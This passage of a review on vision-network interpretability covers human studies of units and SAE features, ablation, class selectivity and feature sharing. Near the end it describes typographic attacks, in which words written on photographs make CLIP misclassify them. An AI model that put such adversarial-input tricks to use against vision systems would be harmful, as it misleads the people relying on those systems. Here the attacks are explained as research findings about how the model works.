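When the reference images were photographs, people chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every network. None was clearly easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and the newest designs did slightly worse. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent but was not clearly related to people's scores. When the reference images were synthetic, people scored lower, and their scores tended to be lower for more accurate networks.

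Zimmermann and colleagues warn that even 80 per cent overstates how well people understood the units. People did much worse when the test photographs came from less extreme parts of each unit's range. The study also covers a limited range of network sizes, and its largest network is far smaller than the models Dravid and colleagues examined later, which had up to 5 billion weights.

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar each test image looks to the reference images and predicts which test image a person would choose. Its scores agreed well with people's, so the researchers could apply it to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units. Networks differed in interpretability mostly because some had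 more very unclear units than others.

That pattern suggests another explanation for the earlier result. A network that spreads its features over many units could have directions that are easy to interpret even if its single units are not. Testing only single units would then measure how closely the features line up with units, rather than how easy the features are to understand.

### Comparing units with learned directions

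In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) had people take tests on both units and directions from the same networks. They recruited 481 participants for three experiments with the choice task, using 80 units from a ResNet-50 and 80 from a VGG-16.

They found the directions by matrix factorisation, not with an SAE. For each unit, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and recorded the activity of its whole layer. They then looked for ten directions, none with negative weights, that could be added in different amounts to approximate this activity. They kept the direction that was strongest in the most photographs. People saw examples of either the unit or this direction.

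The first experiment used the original task, which people can sometimes solve without knowing what the unit responds to. For example, if all the weakly exciting examples show monkeys, a person can simply reject the test image with a monkey. In the other two experiments, Colin and colleagues therefore chose weakly exciting examples from the same ImageNet classes as the strongly exciting ones, or from related classes.

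| Experiment | Units (% correct) | Directions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| ResNet-50, matched classes | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| VGG-16, matched classes | 77.1 | 81.5 |

People did better with directions than with single units in all three experiments. The gap for the ResNet-50 grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points when the classes matched, so guessing from the subject of the photographs can't explain the advantage. Directions from deeper layers were also easier to recognise than those from shallow layers, while units showed no reliable trend with depth.

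The ResNet-50 and the VGG-16 had similar clarity scores for units, but the ResNet-50 scored higher for directions. Colin and colleagues suggest that the ResNet-50's features are spread over more units. They measured how close each direction came to a single unit, from 0 (equal weight on every unit) to 1 (all weight on one unit). The average was 0.40 for the ResNet-50 and 0.45 for the VGG-16.

But the comparison somewhat favours directions. Suppose a unit's top 300 photographs show cat faces and car fronts. The factorisation would probably find a separate direction for each, and the participant would see only the more common one. Recognising one kind of image is easier than recognising both. The study therefore shows that people can understand a mixed unit better once an algorithm has separated its parts, but not that the network represents those parts as separate features. It would help to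 know how much of the unit's activity the ten directions explain together.

### A problem with the choice task

Two years later, the same team found that people can solve some of the choice tasks without useful examples of what a unit responds to. In a control experiment for *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), they replaced the strongly exciting examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked about 25,000th out of 50,000. Participants could learn little from these about what excites the unit, so they should have been right half the time. They were right 60.0 per cent of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. The weakly exciting examples had apparently helped them eliminate the wrong answer, especially for the ResNet-50.

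This undermines the 2023 ranking, in which the ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and the transformer 80. If we subtract each network's score in the control experiment, the order reverses, with the transformer at 26.4 points and the ResNet-50 at 23.

However, the reversal depends on subtracting the baselines from the raw scores. The ResNet-50's higher baseline leaves room for a gain of only 40 points, compared with 46.4 for the transformer. The two networks achieved nearly the same share of their possible gains, 57.5 per cent for the ResNet-50 (23/40) and 56.9 per cent for the transformer (26.4/46.4). The control shows that raw scores from different networks aren't comparable, but it doesn't show that the transformer is easier to interpret.

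### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice task with two tasks that have no wrong option to rule out. They tested six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on labeled images. The other four were foundation models, which are trained broadly so that people can adapt them to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with captions.

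For each network, the researchers trained a TopK SAE on the last layer or the one before it. The SAE had ten times as many entries as the layer has numbers per patch, and it kept 38 entries active for each patch. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers then chose the three entries that contributed most to the network's classification. They excluded entries that were active on more than 10 per cent of patches, which left about 500 to 1,300 different entries per network.

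In both tasks, people saw a synthetic image for the entry, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing which parts of those photographs mattered. In the *pointing* task, they also saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the entry to be active.

The score depends on how the heatmap value at the click ranks among all the pixels in the photograph. A click scores 1 at the highest value, 0.5 at the average and 0 at the lowest. Suppose the entry is active in only a small area, so the average value ranks above 70 per cent of the pixels. A click whose value ranks above 94 per cent is four fifths of the way in rank from the average to the top, so it scores 0.9. A click whose value ranks above 35 per cent is halfway from the bottom to the average, so it scores 0.25.

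Random clicks would average 0.40 in this example, not the 0.5 that Colin and colleagues call chance. Seventy per cent of them would land below the average value and score 0.25 on average, and the rest would average 0.75. The more concentrated an entry's activity, the lower the average score from random clicks. People might also do better than random by clicking on the main object, since entries that matter for classification are often active there. A comparison group that saw only the new photograph would show how much this helps.

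In the *describing* task, people wrote a short description of the entry and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Plausibility is how similar a description is to the active parts of the nine photographs. CLIP measures this similarity, and the chance level is 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same entry. The table shows median scores for pointing (as percentages), plausibility and agreement, and average confidence. The analysis covers about 13,400 answers from 377 people who passed the quality checks.

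| Network | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (labels) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (labels) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the label-trained network of similar size, on pointing, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2's entries, but they were worst at predicting where those entries would be active and agreed least about what they represented. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has understood a feature.

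The size of the gap is less certain. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B got 73.8, DINOv3 72.4 and CLIP 72.2. ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained well behind ViT-B. The study also used ImageNet photographs and chose entries by importance for ImageNet classes, which may favour networks trained on class labels.

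More capable networks may well have less interpretable features, although Colin and colleagues conclude that a network's ability is a poor predictor of its interpretability. Across the six networks they tested, all the correlations between interpretability and performance on classification and segmentation were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. Neither these correlations nor those with the grouping of patches into objects were statistically significant, but with only six networks, even a strong correlation can fail to reach significance.

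The clearest pattern was that people understood entries better when the entries' activity was concentrated in a small region. Networks with more concentrated entries scored higher on pointing (a correlation of 0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). This makes sense, because people can learn more from a heatmap that highlights one ear than from one that covers half the photograph. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did much better at pointing than DINOv2, but the two networks differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that this part of the training was responsible.

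### Unstable dictionaries and missing activity

If an SAE finds features that really exist in a network, training it again should find them again. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each network from different random starting weights. They counted an entry as recurring if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with an entry in the second dictionary. In DINOv2, 84 per cent of entries recurred, and in ViT-B 80 per cent did, but only about 50 per cent recurred in CLIP and DINOv3. The test was lenient, since two directions almost 60 degrees apart would still count as a match.

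Leaving out the entries that didn't recur changed the pointing scores by no more than 3.3 points, so instability doesn't explain the differences between the networks. But the instability makes it harder to treat any one entry as a feature of the network. People could often predict where CLIP's entries would be active, yet about half of those entries might have been replaced by others if the SAE had begun training from different starting values.

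The reconstructions also captured only 71 to 90 per cent of the variation in the layers' activity. Liao and colleagues' SAEs captured more than 99 per cent, but they allowed up to 256 active entries at a time instead of 38. Allowing more active entries makes a reconstruction more accurate, but it then takes more entries to explain what the network is doing at any position.

Colin and colleagues argue that reconstruction quality doesn't explain their ranking, because ViT-S and ViT-B have almost the same quality but different pointing scores. Across all six networks, though, those with better reconstructions tended to have lower pointing scores (rank correlation about −0.77). ViT-S, ViT-B and CLIP had the least complete reconstructions, at 71 to 73 per cent, and the three highest pointing scores. SigLIP had the most complete, at 90 per cent, and nearly the lowest pointing score. Six networks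 are too few to settle the question, but an SAE may look easier to interpret partly because it leaves out activity that is hard to interpret.

Cammarata has a more basic objection. He thinks the original units mostly aren't so tangled that it makes sense to study an SAE's approximation of them. He argues that researchers should study the network's own units and connections instead of designing ever more sophisticated ways to reconstruct their activity.

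If he is right, an SAE would add little, because its entries would mostly repeat clear units or blend several of them into something vaguer. Several of Gorton's entries do closely match known curve detectors. The directions from the ResNet-50 and VGG-16, however, are clearly not copies of single units. The ResNet-50's directions score 0.40 on average, the same as a direction in a 512-unit layer with equal weight on about 195 units and none on the rest. This could mean that the network spreads features over many units, or that the algorithm blends units the network keeps separate.

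The last layer of Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 would be a good place to test this. If its units are as clear as he reports, people should do about as well on the pointing task with them as with the entries of an SAE trained on the same layer.

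## Does the network depend on the concept a unit seems to encode?

Being able to predict exactly where a unit will be active doesn't show whether the network depends on it. A unit in a scene classifier might respond to every bed in a collection of photographs while the next layer gives it tiny weights. Its activity would then correlate with the network's score for "bedroom" while barely affecting it. Researchers test whether a unit matters by ablation, setting its output to zero in every image and counting how many images the network then gets wrong.

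Neuroscientists faced a similar problem with cells that respond to faces. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recounts how they damaged, silenced or stimulated these cells and established that the cells play a causal role in face perception. Such experiments are much easier in vision networks, where an influential early result suggested that the networks hardly depend on selective units.

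### Selective units that seemed unimportant

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that a network that memorises the label of each training image has more to store than one that finds a general rule. It should therefore use more of its capacity, so removing a random unit should be more likely to harm its performance.

To test this, they shuffled some of the training labels, which forces a network to memorise them, and then removed units in random order. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on correct ones. The researchers also trained 200 networks on the correct labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst.

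They then asked whether a unit's class selectivity predicts how much the network needs it. They defined

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b),

where a is the unit's average activation for its preferred class and b is its average for all other classes. If a is 6 and b is 2, selectivity is 4/8, or 0.5. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1.

In a network that reads handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removing it (0.095). In the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation was negative (−0.428), mostly because of the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or synthesising images for them, may be misleading.

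However, they measured selectivity for classes, not features, and they say their results may not carry over to features. The two kinds of selectivity can differ a lot. For example, six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals. If a unit has an activation of 5 for every animal and 0 for everything else, it matches the concept "animal" perfectly, but b is 25/9, or about 2.8, so its class selectivity is only 0.29.

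### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but calculated accuracy separately for each class. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, they removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. When they removed a unit that responds to waterfalls, accuracy for the "waterfall" class fell by 50 points.

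Overall accuracy barely reflects this damage because it is averaged over so many classes. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers it by just 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

With 365 classes, the largest drop in accuracy could be large partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues compared removing units with removing random directions from the same layer, and the largest drops were smaller for random directions. They also found that removing more selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less, but reduce accuracy on the most affected class more. This agrees with the earlier result but changes its interpretation.

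They also tested whether a unit's label helps predict its role. They trained a simple classifier on three copies of the network to predict which class a unit's removal would hurt most, based on how well the unit matched the concepts in Network Dissection. On two other copies, the classifier was right for 39 per cent of units, compared with about 0.3 per cent for random guessing among 365 classes. The labels therefore do help predict what units do for the network, although the prediction was wrong for most units.

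Bau and colleagues give the clearest example in their 2020 study of VGG-16, which also classifies scenes. They removed the 512 units in the last convolutional layer one at a time and ranked each by how much its removal lowered accuracy on the class "ski resort". Network Dissection had labelled the four most important units snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing the snow unit alone lowered accuracy for ski resorts by 9 to 10 per cent, according to Feucht and Bau. Bau and colleagues then removed larger groups of units and tested the network on photographs they hadn't used for the ranking.

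| Units kept in the layer | Ski resort or not (% correct) | All 365 scenes (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0 | not reported |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7 | 2.1 |
| Chance | 50 | 0.27 |

The middle column is balanced accuracy, which gives ski resorts the same weight as all other scenes combined. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a score of 81.4 per cent means it recognises about 63 per cent of ski resorts. Removing four units cuts this to about 28 per cent, and removing 20 cuts it to about 7 per cent, but the network remains almost as good at recognising scenes overall.

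Results were similar for other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

Bau and colleagues chose the four units by the damage that removing them caused, and looked at the labels afterwards. Snow and mountains make sense for a ski resort, but people might also have found a way to explain "sky" or "person". An experiment without ablation supports their interpretation. They made tiny, invisible changes to a photograph of a ski resort so that the network labelled it a bedroom. The changes reduced the activity of the snow, mountain, house and tree units and raised the activity of units for beds, heads and sofas.

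### Backup units and weak signals

Removing units one at a time also misses cases where several have the same effect. Suppose a photograph scores 10 for "ski resort" and 6 for "mountain", and two snow units each contribute 3 to the "ski resort" score and nothing to the other. Removing either unit leaves "ski resort" ahead, 7 to 6, but removing both puts it behind, 4 to 6. Testing each unit separately would suggest that neither matters. Such redundancy is plausible because many units can share one label, as Freiesleben pointed out about the airplane units in ResNet.

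Zhou and colleagues measured the combined effect of removing several units by removing them one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

Training affects how widely a network spreads a task across units. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet while randomly switching off half of the units in the last convolutional layer at each step. After training, no single unit in that layer mattered much to any class, and fewer units matched a concept. Some units in the layer below became more important.

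Another reason selectivity predicts importance poorly is that it ignores how active a unit is. A unit with an average activation of 0.02 for dogs and 0 for everything else has a selectivity of 1, but may contribute almost nothing to any score. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested both properties in AlexNet and three other networks. For each class, they divided a layer's units into 16 equal groups by how much more they responded to that class than to others, and by how active they were overall. They then removed one group at a time and recorded how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of its 1,000 classes.

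Removing the group that was both most selective and most active usually did by far the most damage. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, removing it pushed "bookcase" down by almost 300 places in the ranking. The pattern was weaker in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, where other groups also mattered.

Hayne and colleagues also trained probes to recognise a class from each group. Some of the best probes used units that respond less to the class than to other things, yet removing those units didn't make the network worse at recognising it. A probe can learn that low activation in a unit is evidence for a particular bird. But setting the unit to zero barely changes the network's response to photographs of that bird, because the unit's activation was already close to zero. Removing the unit might instead make the network classify other photographs as the bird, which an experiment would miss if it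 measured accuracy only on photographs of the bird.

*Number detectors*, units that respond most strongly to images with a particular number of items, have a convincing label but little importance. *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks* kept only the units most relevant to behaviour and found that the number detectors weren't critical to how the network as a whole represents number.

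In vision transformers, a feature can be strongly active without supporting the network's classification. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) compared sparse autoencoders trained on activations with others trained on contributions, meaning how much each part of a layer affects the output. In the late layers of ViT-B, the features that drove the classification were no longer the most active ones, and the most active features tended to work against the classification.

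### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what a finished network relies on, but not whether it had to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing what training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity.

A positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. Selectivity is the same index as before, averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers.

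They trained a ResNet18 on TinyImageNet 20 times for each value of α. With α at zero, average selectivity was 0.35 and accuracy was 51.6 per cent. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6 per cent. A typical unit responded about twice as strongly to its preferred class as to the others when α was zero, and about 1.6 times as strongly when α was −1. Accuracy returned to its original level when selectivity reached 0.12, and declined further when selectivity fell below 0.10.

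A smaller network trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity was cut by a factor of 20, almost to zero. But rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. The ResNet18's accuracy had dropped to about 25 per cent by the time α, the weight on the reward, reached 5.

Training could reduce the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to directions across several units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the directions with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell overall, so the selectivity hadn't simply moved to combinations of units. But it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, so some of the selectivity there may have moved.

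The experiment shows that training can produce a good network without highly class-selective units, but an ordinary network that has some may still use them. Bau and colleagues' network might have learned to recognise ski resorts without a snow unit, but the one they tested performed worse when they removed it. So the experiment doesn't justify Meta AI's argument, in a 2020 article about this work, that researchers shouldn't try to understand networks by focusing on "cat neurons" if a network can recognise cats just as well without them.

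The penalty also applies only to selectivity for classes. As the CIFAR-10 example showed, a unit for fur that responds equally to many animals has low class selectivity, so a network trained with the penalty could still contain many units that match concepts.

### Removing trees from generated pictures

In a network that generates images, the effect of removing a unit is visible in the picture. Bau and colleagues studied a network trained to generate outdoor scenes with churches. In one of its middle layers, they switched off the 20 units whose activity best overlapped the trees in its pictures. Over 10,000 images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 per cent.

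This tests the labels more directly than the ski-resort experiment did, because the researchers chose the units by label and then measured the effect. Other objects stayed the same, and the pictures looked about as realistic as before. The network generated walls and windows where a tree had covered part of a church.

They also forced 20 door units to be highly active at chosen places in the picture. On a building, this usually produced a door whose size and style suited the building, most easily where there had been a window. On a tree or in the sky, it produced almost no doors. The units therefore help to cause doors, but whether one appears also depends on how later layers process the surroundings.

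Removing the 20 tree units left almost half of the tree area intact, so other units must also help to produce trees. Bau and colleagues found a similar case in the network that generates kitchens. One unit's activity predicts with 78.2 per cent accuracy whether a picture will contain a large window, but the network often generates large windows when this unit is inactive.

### Five colour units

*A Critical Analysis of Color Neurons in Vision Models*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), presents the strictest recent test of single units. Under its criteria, an interpretation of a unit must be complete, falsifiable and relevant. A complete interpretation accounts for all of the unit's behaviour, not just its strongest responses. A falsifiable one makes predictions that an experiment could prove wrong. A relevant one describes something that affects what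 the network does.

Earlier studies of colour units often relied on a single index. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) explains that researchers compute it by taking the 100 image patches that excite a unit most, converting them to greyscale and measuring how far the unit's activation falls. A large fall shows that colour matters to the unit's strongest responses, but not which colours the unit responds to, how it behaves when its activation is lower, or whether the network uses the colour information it carries.

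The ICML study combined four kinds of test: ablation, artificial images with controlled colours, sorting of natural photographs, and changes to the input images. A hypothetical unit that seems to encode orange illustrates what each test can contribute.

- *Artificial images* test a prediction that could easily fail. Plain patches of every hue should excite the unit only near orange.
- *Natural photographs* help to test completeness. Those that excite the unit moderately should also contain some orange, and those that leave it silent should contain none.
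- *Changes to the input* separate colour from objects. If someone recolours a pumpkin blue, the unit should stop responding, although the shape is still there.
- *Ablation* tests relevance. Switching the unit off should change the network's output, particularly where orange helps to identify something.

Five units met all three criteria. They came from a ResNet50 and two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32, and responded to different parts of the colour spectrum. Some were excitatory (certain colours raise their activation), while others were inhibitory (certain colours lower it) or bimodal (they respond to two separate ranges of colour).

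This is good evidence that some single units can be understood rigorously, in transformers as well as in a convolutional network. But five units are too few to show how many others would pass. Colour is also unusually easy to test, as are the curves that some InceptionV1 units detect, so a unit for wheels or dogs' heads might not meet the same standard.

### What ablation can get wrong

Setting a unit to zero can disrupt the later layers as well as remove the unit's information. If a unit has an activation of zero in nine photographs out of ten and 10 in the tenth, zeroing it only gives the later layers a value they usually receive. But suppose a unit's activation always lies between 8 and 12, and a later unit gives it a weight of 0.5. Zeroing the first unit then lowers the later unit's sum by about 5 in every photograph, which may be enough to silence the later unit. The network might then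 fail because it is receiving activity unlike any that occurred in training, rather than because it has lost useful information.

An alternative to setting units to zero is to fix each one at its average activation. But the usually silent unit has an average of 1, a value it never takes. Morcos and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 networks and found that fixing units at their averages did more damage than setting them to zero.

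Removing many units at once is more likely to produce activity that real images rarely cause. A photograph of a snowy slope, for example, would hardly ever leave the snow, mountain and tree units all inactive. But when Bau and colleagues removed 20 units in the ski-resort experiment, accuracy over all scenes fell by only 0.7 points, so the network wasn't malfunctioning in general. Checking accuracy on the classes that should be unaffected is a simple way to tell specific damage from general disruption.

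Removing a unit can also lead to the opposite error. The network may perform as well as before even though it had been using the unit, because other units can compensate for the loss. Removing groups of units helps, but researchers have to know which units to remove together. Methods that test for information instead of removing units have a similar problem. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) tests whether a group of units carries information that the rest of the layer lacks. If two units detect the same pattern, each may fail the test because the other carries the same information.

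The result also depends on what researchers measure. *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (Bocini, 2025) examined a version of CLIP that turns an image into a list of 640 numbers. Bocini silenced or doubled the activity of ten highly selective units and measured how much the list changed. The units had almost identical selectivity scores, but a combined score that also covered causal effect, robustness and human recognition separated them better. A large change in the list shows that a unit affects the output, but not that it affects the part related to its supposed concept.

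Removing a unit can hurt recognition of the expected class even if the unit's label is wrong. The snow unit might respond to any large white surface, and removing it would still hurt recognition of ski resorts. Researchers can test the label by editing the image instead of the network. *LINE* (2026), a method that uses a language model to describe units, includes such a test. An image generator removed volcanoes from photographs that activated a "volcano" unit, and the unit's activation dropped almost to zero. Removing steam trains had the same effect on a unit labelled "steam train".

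Editing a photograph shows which features activate a unit, and ablation shows how the unit affects the network's output, so the two could be combined. If the snow unit helps the network recognise ski resorts by detecting snow, switching it off should lower the "ski resort" score for the original photographs but make little difference for copies with grass in place of the snow.

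## Are the same features used to recognise different kinds of object?

A unit that detects snow could help a network recognise igloos and glaciers as well as ski resorts. Some sharing seems unavoidable, since a layer of 512 units can't give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes a unit of its own. But "reuse" can mean several things, and researchers have tested three of them:

- *Shared response* means that a feature responds to the same part on different kinds of object, such as the wheels of cars, bicycles and buses.
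- *Shared use* means that the scores of several classes depend on the feature.
- *Transfer* means that a network can learn a new class from the feature with little data.

A unit can respond to several kinds of object but contribute mainly to recognising one of them. Suppose a unit has an activation of 4 for any wheel, and its weights are 2 for "bicycle", 0.1 for "car" and 0 for "bus". It responds to all three vehicles, but it adds 8 to the bicycle score, 0.4 to the car score and nothing to the bus score. A unit can also contribute to recognising objects that have no part in common. For example, a unit for grey surfaces might raise the scores of both elephants and battleships.

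### The same part on different objects

In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) searched for part detectors in an AlexNet trained to classify ImageNet photographs and then to detect 20 kinds of object. They used PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the parts of objects. After some cleaning, it covered 105 kinds of part on 16 kinds of object. A car's wheel and a bicycle's wheel count as different parts, so a single unit can match both.

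The researchers treated each peak in a unit's activation map as a detection. Because receptive fields rarely fit a part closely, they fitted a formula for each unit and part that moved and resized the detected box. They counted a detection as correct if the box and the part had an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.4. They scored the detections by average precision, which is high when a detector finds most instances of a part with few false alarms (100 is perfect). They used a search algorithm to pick the best group of units for each part.

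Even with this help, only 34 of the 105 parts reached an average precision of 30 in the last convolutional layer. Horses' torsos scored 72 and cats' heads 59, but horses' ears scored less than 7. Large parts generally did best, though bicycle wheels scored well despite being fairly small. By a looser standard, groups of units found more than half of the instances for 71 parts, but many of these groups also fired often on other things.

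Some units detected the equivalent part on several kinds of object, such as the wheels of both cars and bicycles. To study this without a fixed list of parts, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had two experts examine every combination of the layer's 256 units and the 16 kinds of object. For each combination, the experts saw the ten photographs of that object that activated the unit most strongly, and decided whether the highlighted regions showed the same thing. On average, 7 per cent of units matched a part of a given kind of object, 3 per cent a background and 10 per cent something else, such as a colour.

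Units for backgrounds such as grass were more consistent across objects than units for parts. Some part units matched wheels or legs on several kinds of object, but one matched wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that it may respond to something people haven't noticed. All three parts touch the ground, for example. But the experts saw the top ten photographs for each kind of object separately, so the cow legs may have excited the unit much less than the car wheels did.

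Other studies of convolutional networks found units shared among related objects. *Net2Vec* (2018) describes an AlexNet unit that responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) found units that respond to most wheeled vehicles and little else. Such units often depended on shape, pose or background, while units for colours and some textures responded to unrelated classes. The study found no shared units for some groups, such as devices, probably because devices look so different from one another.

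To test whether a vision transformer uses the same features for different kinds of object, researchers usually match patches. They take the network's activity at one patch, such as one showing a wheel, and find the patch in another photograph with the most similar activity. *DINOv2* (2023), which introduced the model of that name, reports that the model's features match parts across changes in pose and style, as well as regions that serve a similar purpose in different animals or objects.

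Later measurements show that such matches are much less reliable between categories. *Weakly-Supervised Learning of Dense Functional Correspondences* (2025) tested how well models match parts with the same function. DINOv2 did 46.3 per cent worse when the two objects came from different categories than when they came from the same one. A model trained for the task still did 33.3 per cent worse, so much of the difficulty lies in the task. *SOCO* (2026), a benchmark with matching parts across 100 categories, found that vision models transfer matches poorly even between related categories.

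These tests only require a model to pick the right region of the second object. Even if the model's activity for a car's wheel also indicated "car", it could still match a bus's wheel, as long as the bus's other parts matched less well. The poor results therefore suggest that the part features themselves differ somewhat between categories.

### How many class scores draw on a feature?

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also tested whether different classes rely on the same units. They switched off each of the 256 units in turn and recorded how far the score for the correct class fell. For an average class, only nine units had a clearly large effect. In total, 105 units were important to at least one of the 16 classes. They conclude that there is "little sharing" between classes.

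This result is less striking when compared with chance. If each class drew nine of the 256 units at random, the 16 classes would use about 112 different units in total. They actually used 105, so they shared slightly more units than random choice would produce. The classes don't seem to rely on separate sets of units, or to share important units much more than expected by chance.

The cut-off also leaves out units that contribute a little to many classes. The average score for the correct class was 69.2. Switching off a class's important units together lowered it by 48.6, and switching off all the others lowered it by 28.8. The other units therefore matter as a group, and they could be shared between classes more often than the important ones.

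The researchers blacked out parts of the vehicles in the photographs to see which mattered. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, but windows mattered most for buses. The researchers suggest this is because other things often hide the wheels of buses in these photographs. A wheel unit could therefore respond to the wheels of both vehicles but contribute mainly to the car score.

*Choose Your Neuron* (2018) ranked the units for each photograph by how much a small change in a unit's activation would change a class score. The rankings for two photographs of the same class had an average correlation of 0.817, compared with 0.076 for photographs of different classes. A unit's importance for one class therefore barely predicts its importance for another.

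However, an average over all pairs of classes can hide sharing between related ones. If 5 per cent of pairs had a correlation of 0.6 and the rest had 0.05, the average would still be only about 0.08. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), which introduced a tool for exploring what classes have in common, gives an example from GoogLeNet, in which seven vehicle classes were linked by influential concepts, the strongest being car windows. Wheels weren't among the most influential, although the car detector in the same network takes input from both wheel and window detectors.

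The same question arises for whole tasks. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 entries on DINOv2. They examined three simple readouts of the network's features, one for naming objects, one for outlining them and one for estimating distance. They measured an entry's importance to a task by multiplying its average activation by the weight the readout gave it.

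The three tasks often used sets of entries that overlapped very little. The 50 most important entries for outlining all responded to borders. Those for estimating distance responded to perspective lines, shadows or sudden changes in fine detail. Naming objects used a wider range of entries, perhaps because that readout has many more outputs.

For classes such as rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important entries was active everywhere except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. They stop responding when the animal is removed from the picture, so they aren't background detectors. A class score can therefore depend heavily on a feature that isn't active on any part of the object.

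The low overlap may be partly due to the dictionary's size. A large sparse autoencoder can split a broad feature into narrower ones, as Gorton's apparently did with a boundary unit in InceptionV1. If one entry responded to the borders of animals and another to the borders of buildings, they would count as separate features even if the network computed both in much the same way. The study shows that different tasks use different entries, but those entries could still depend on the same features in earlier layers.

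### Photographs, drawings and written words

Some units in CLIP respond to the same thing in very different forms. Goh, Olah and colleagues called these units multimodal in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). The best known responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. A photograph of a spider and the printed word share almost no shapes or textures, so visual resemblance can't easily explain why one unit responds to both. CLIP probably learned the connection from captions, which use the same words for all three.

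These units also seem to affect class scores. One unit, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron, responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Adding dollar signs to a photograph of a poodle made CLIP label the dog as a piggy bank. The Decoder describes a simpler case, in which CLIP mistook an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note for an iPod. In an example from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, writing "iPod" eight times across a photograph of a meerkat raised the probability of "iPod" to 95.5 per cent and left "meerkat" with 0.2 per cent.

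These *typographic attacks* show that written words can outweigh the object in the picture. They are weaker evidence about single units, because writing on a photograph changes the activity of many units at once. CLIP could also match the written word to the class name without using a unit that responds to the object. If CLIP classified the poodle with dollar signs as a poodle once the finance unit was switched off, that would show that the error depends on that unit.

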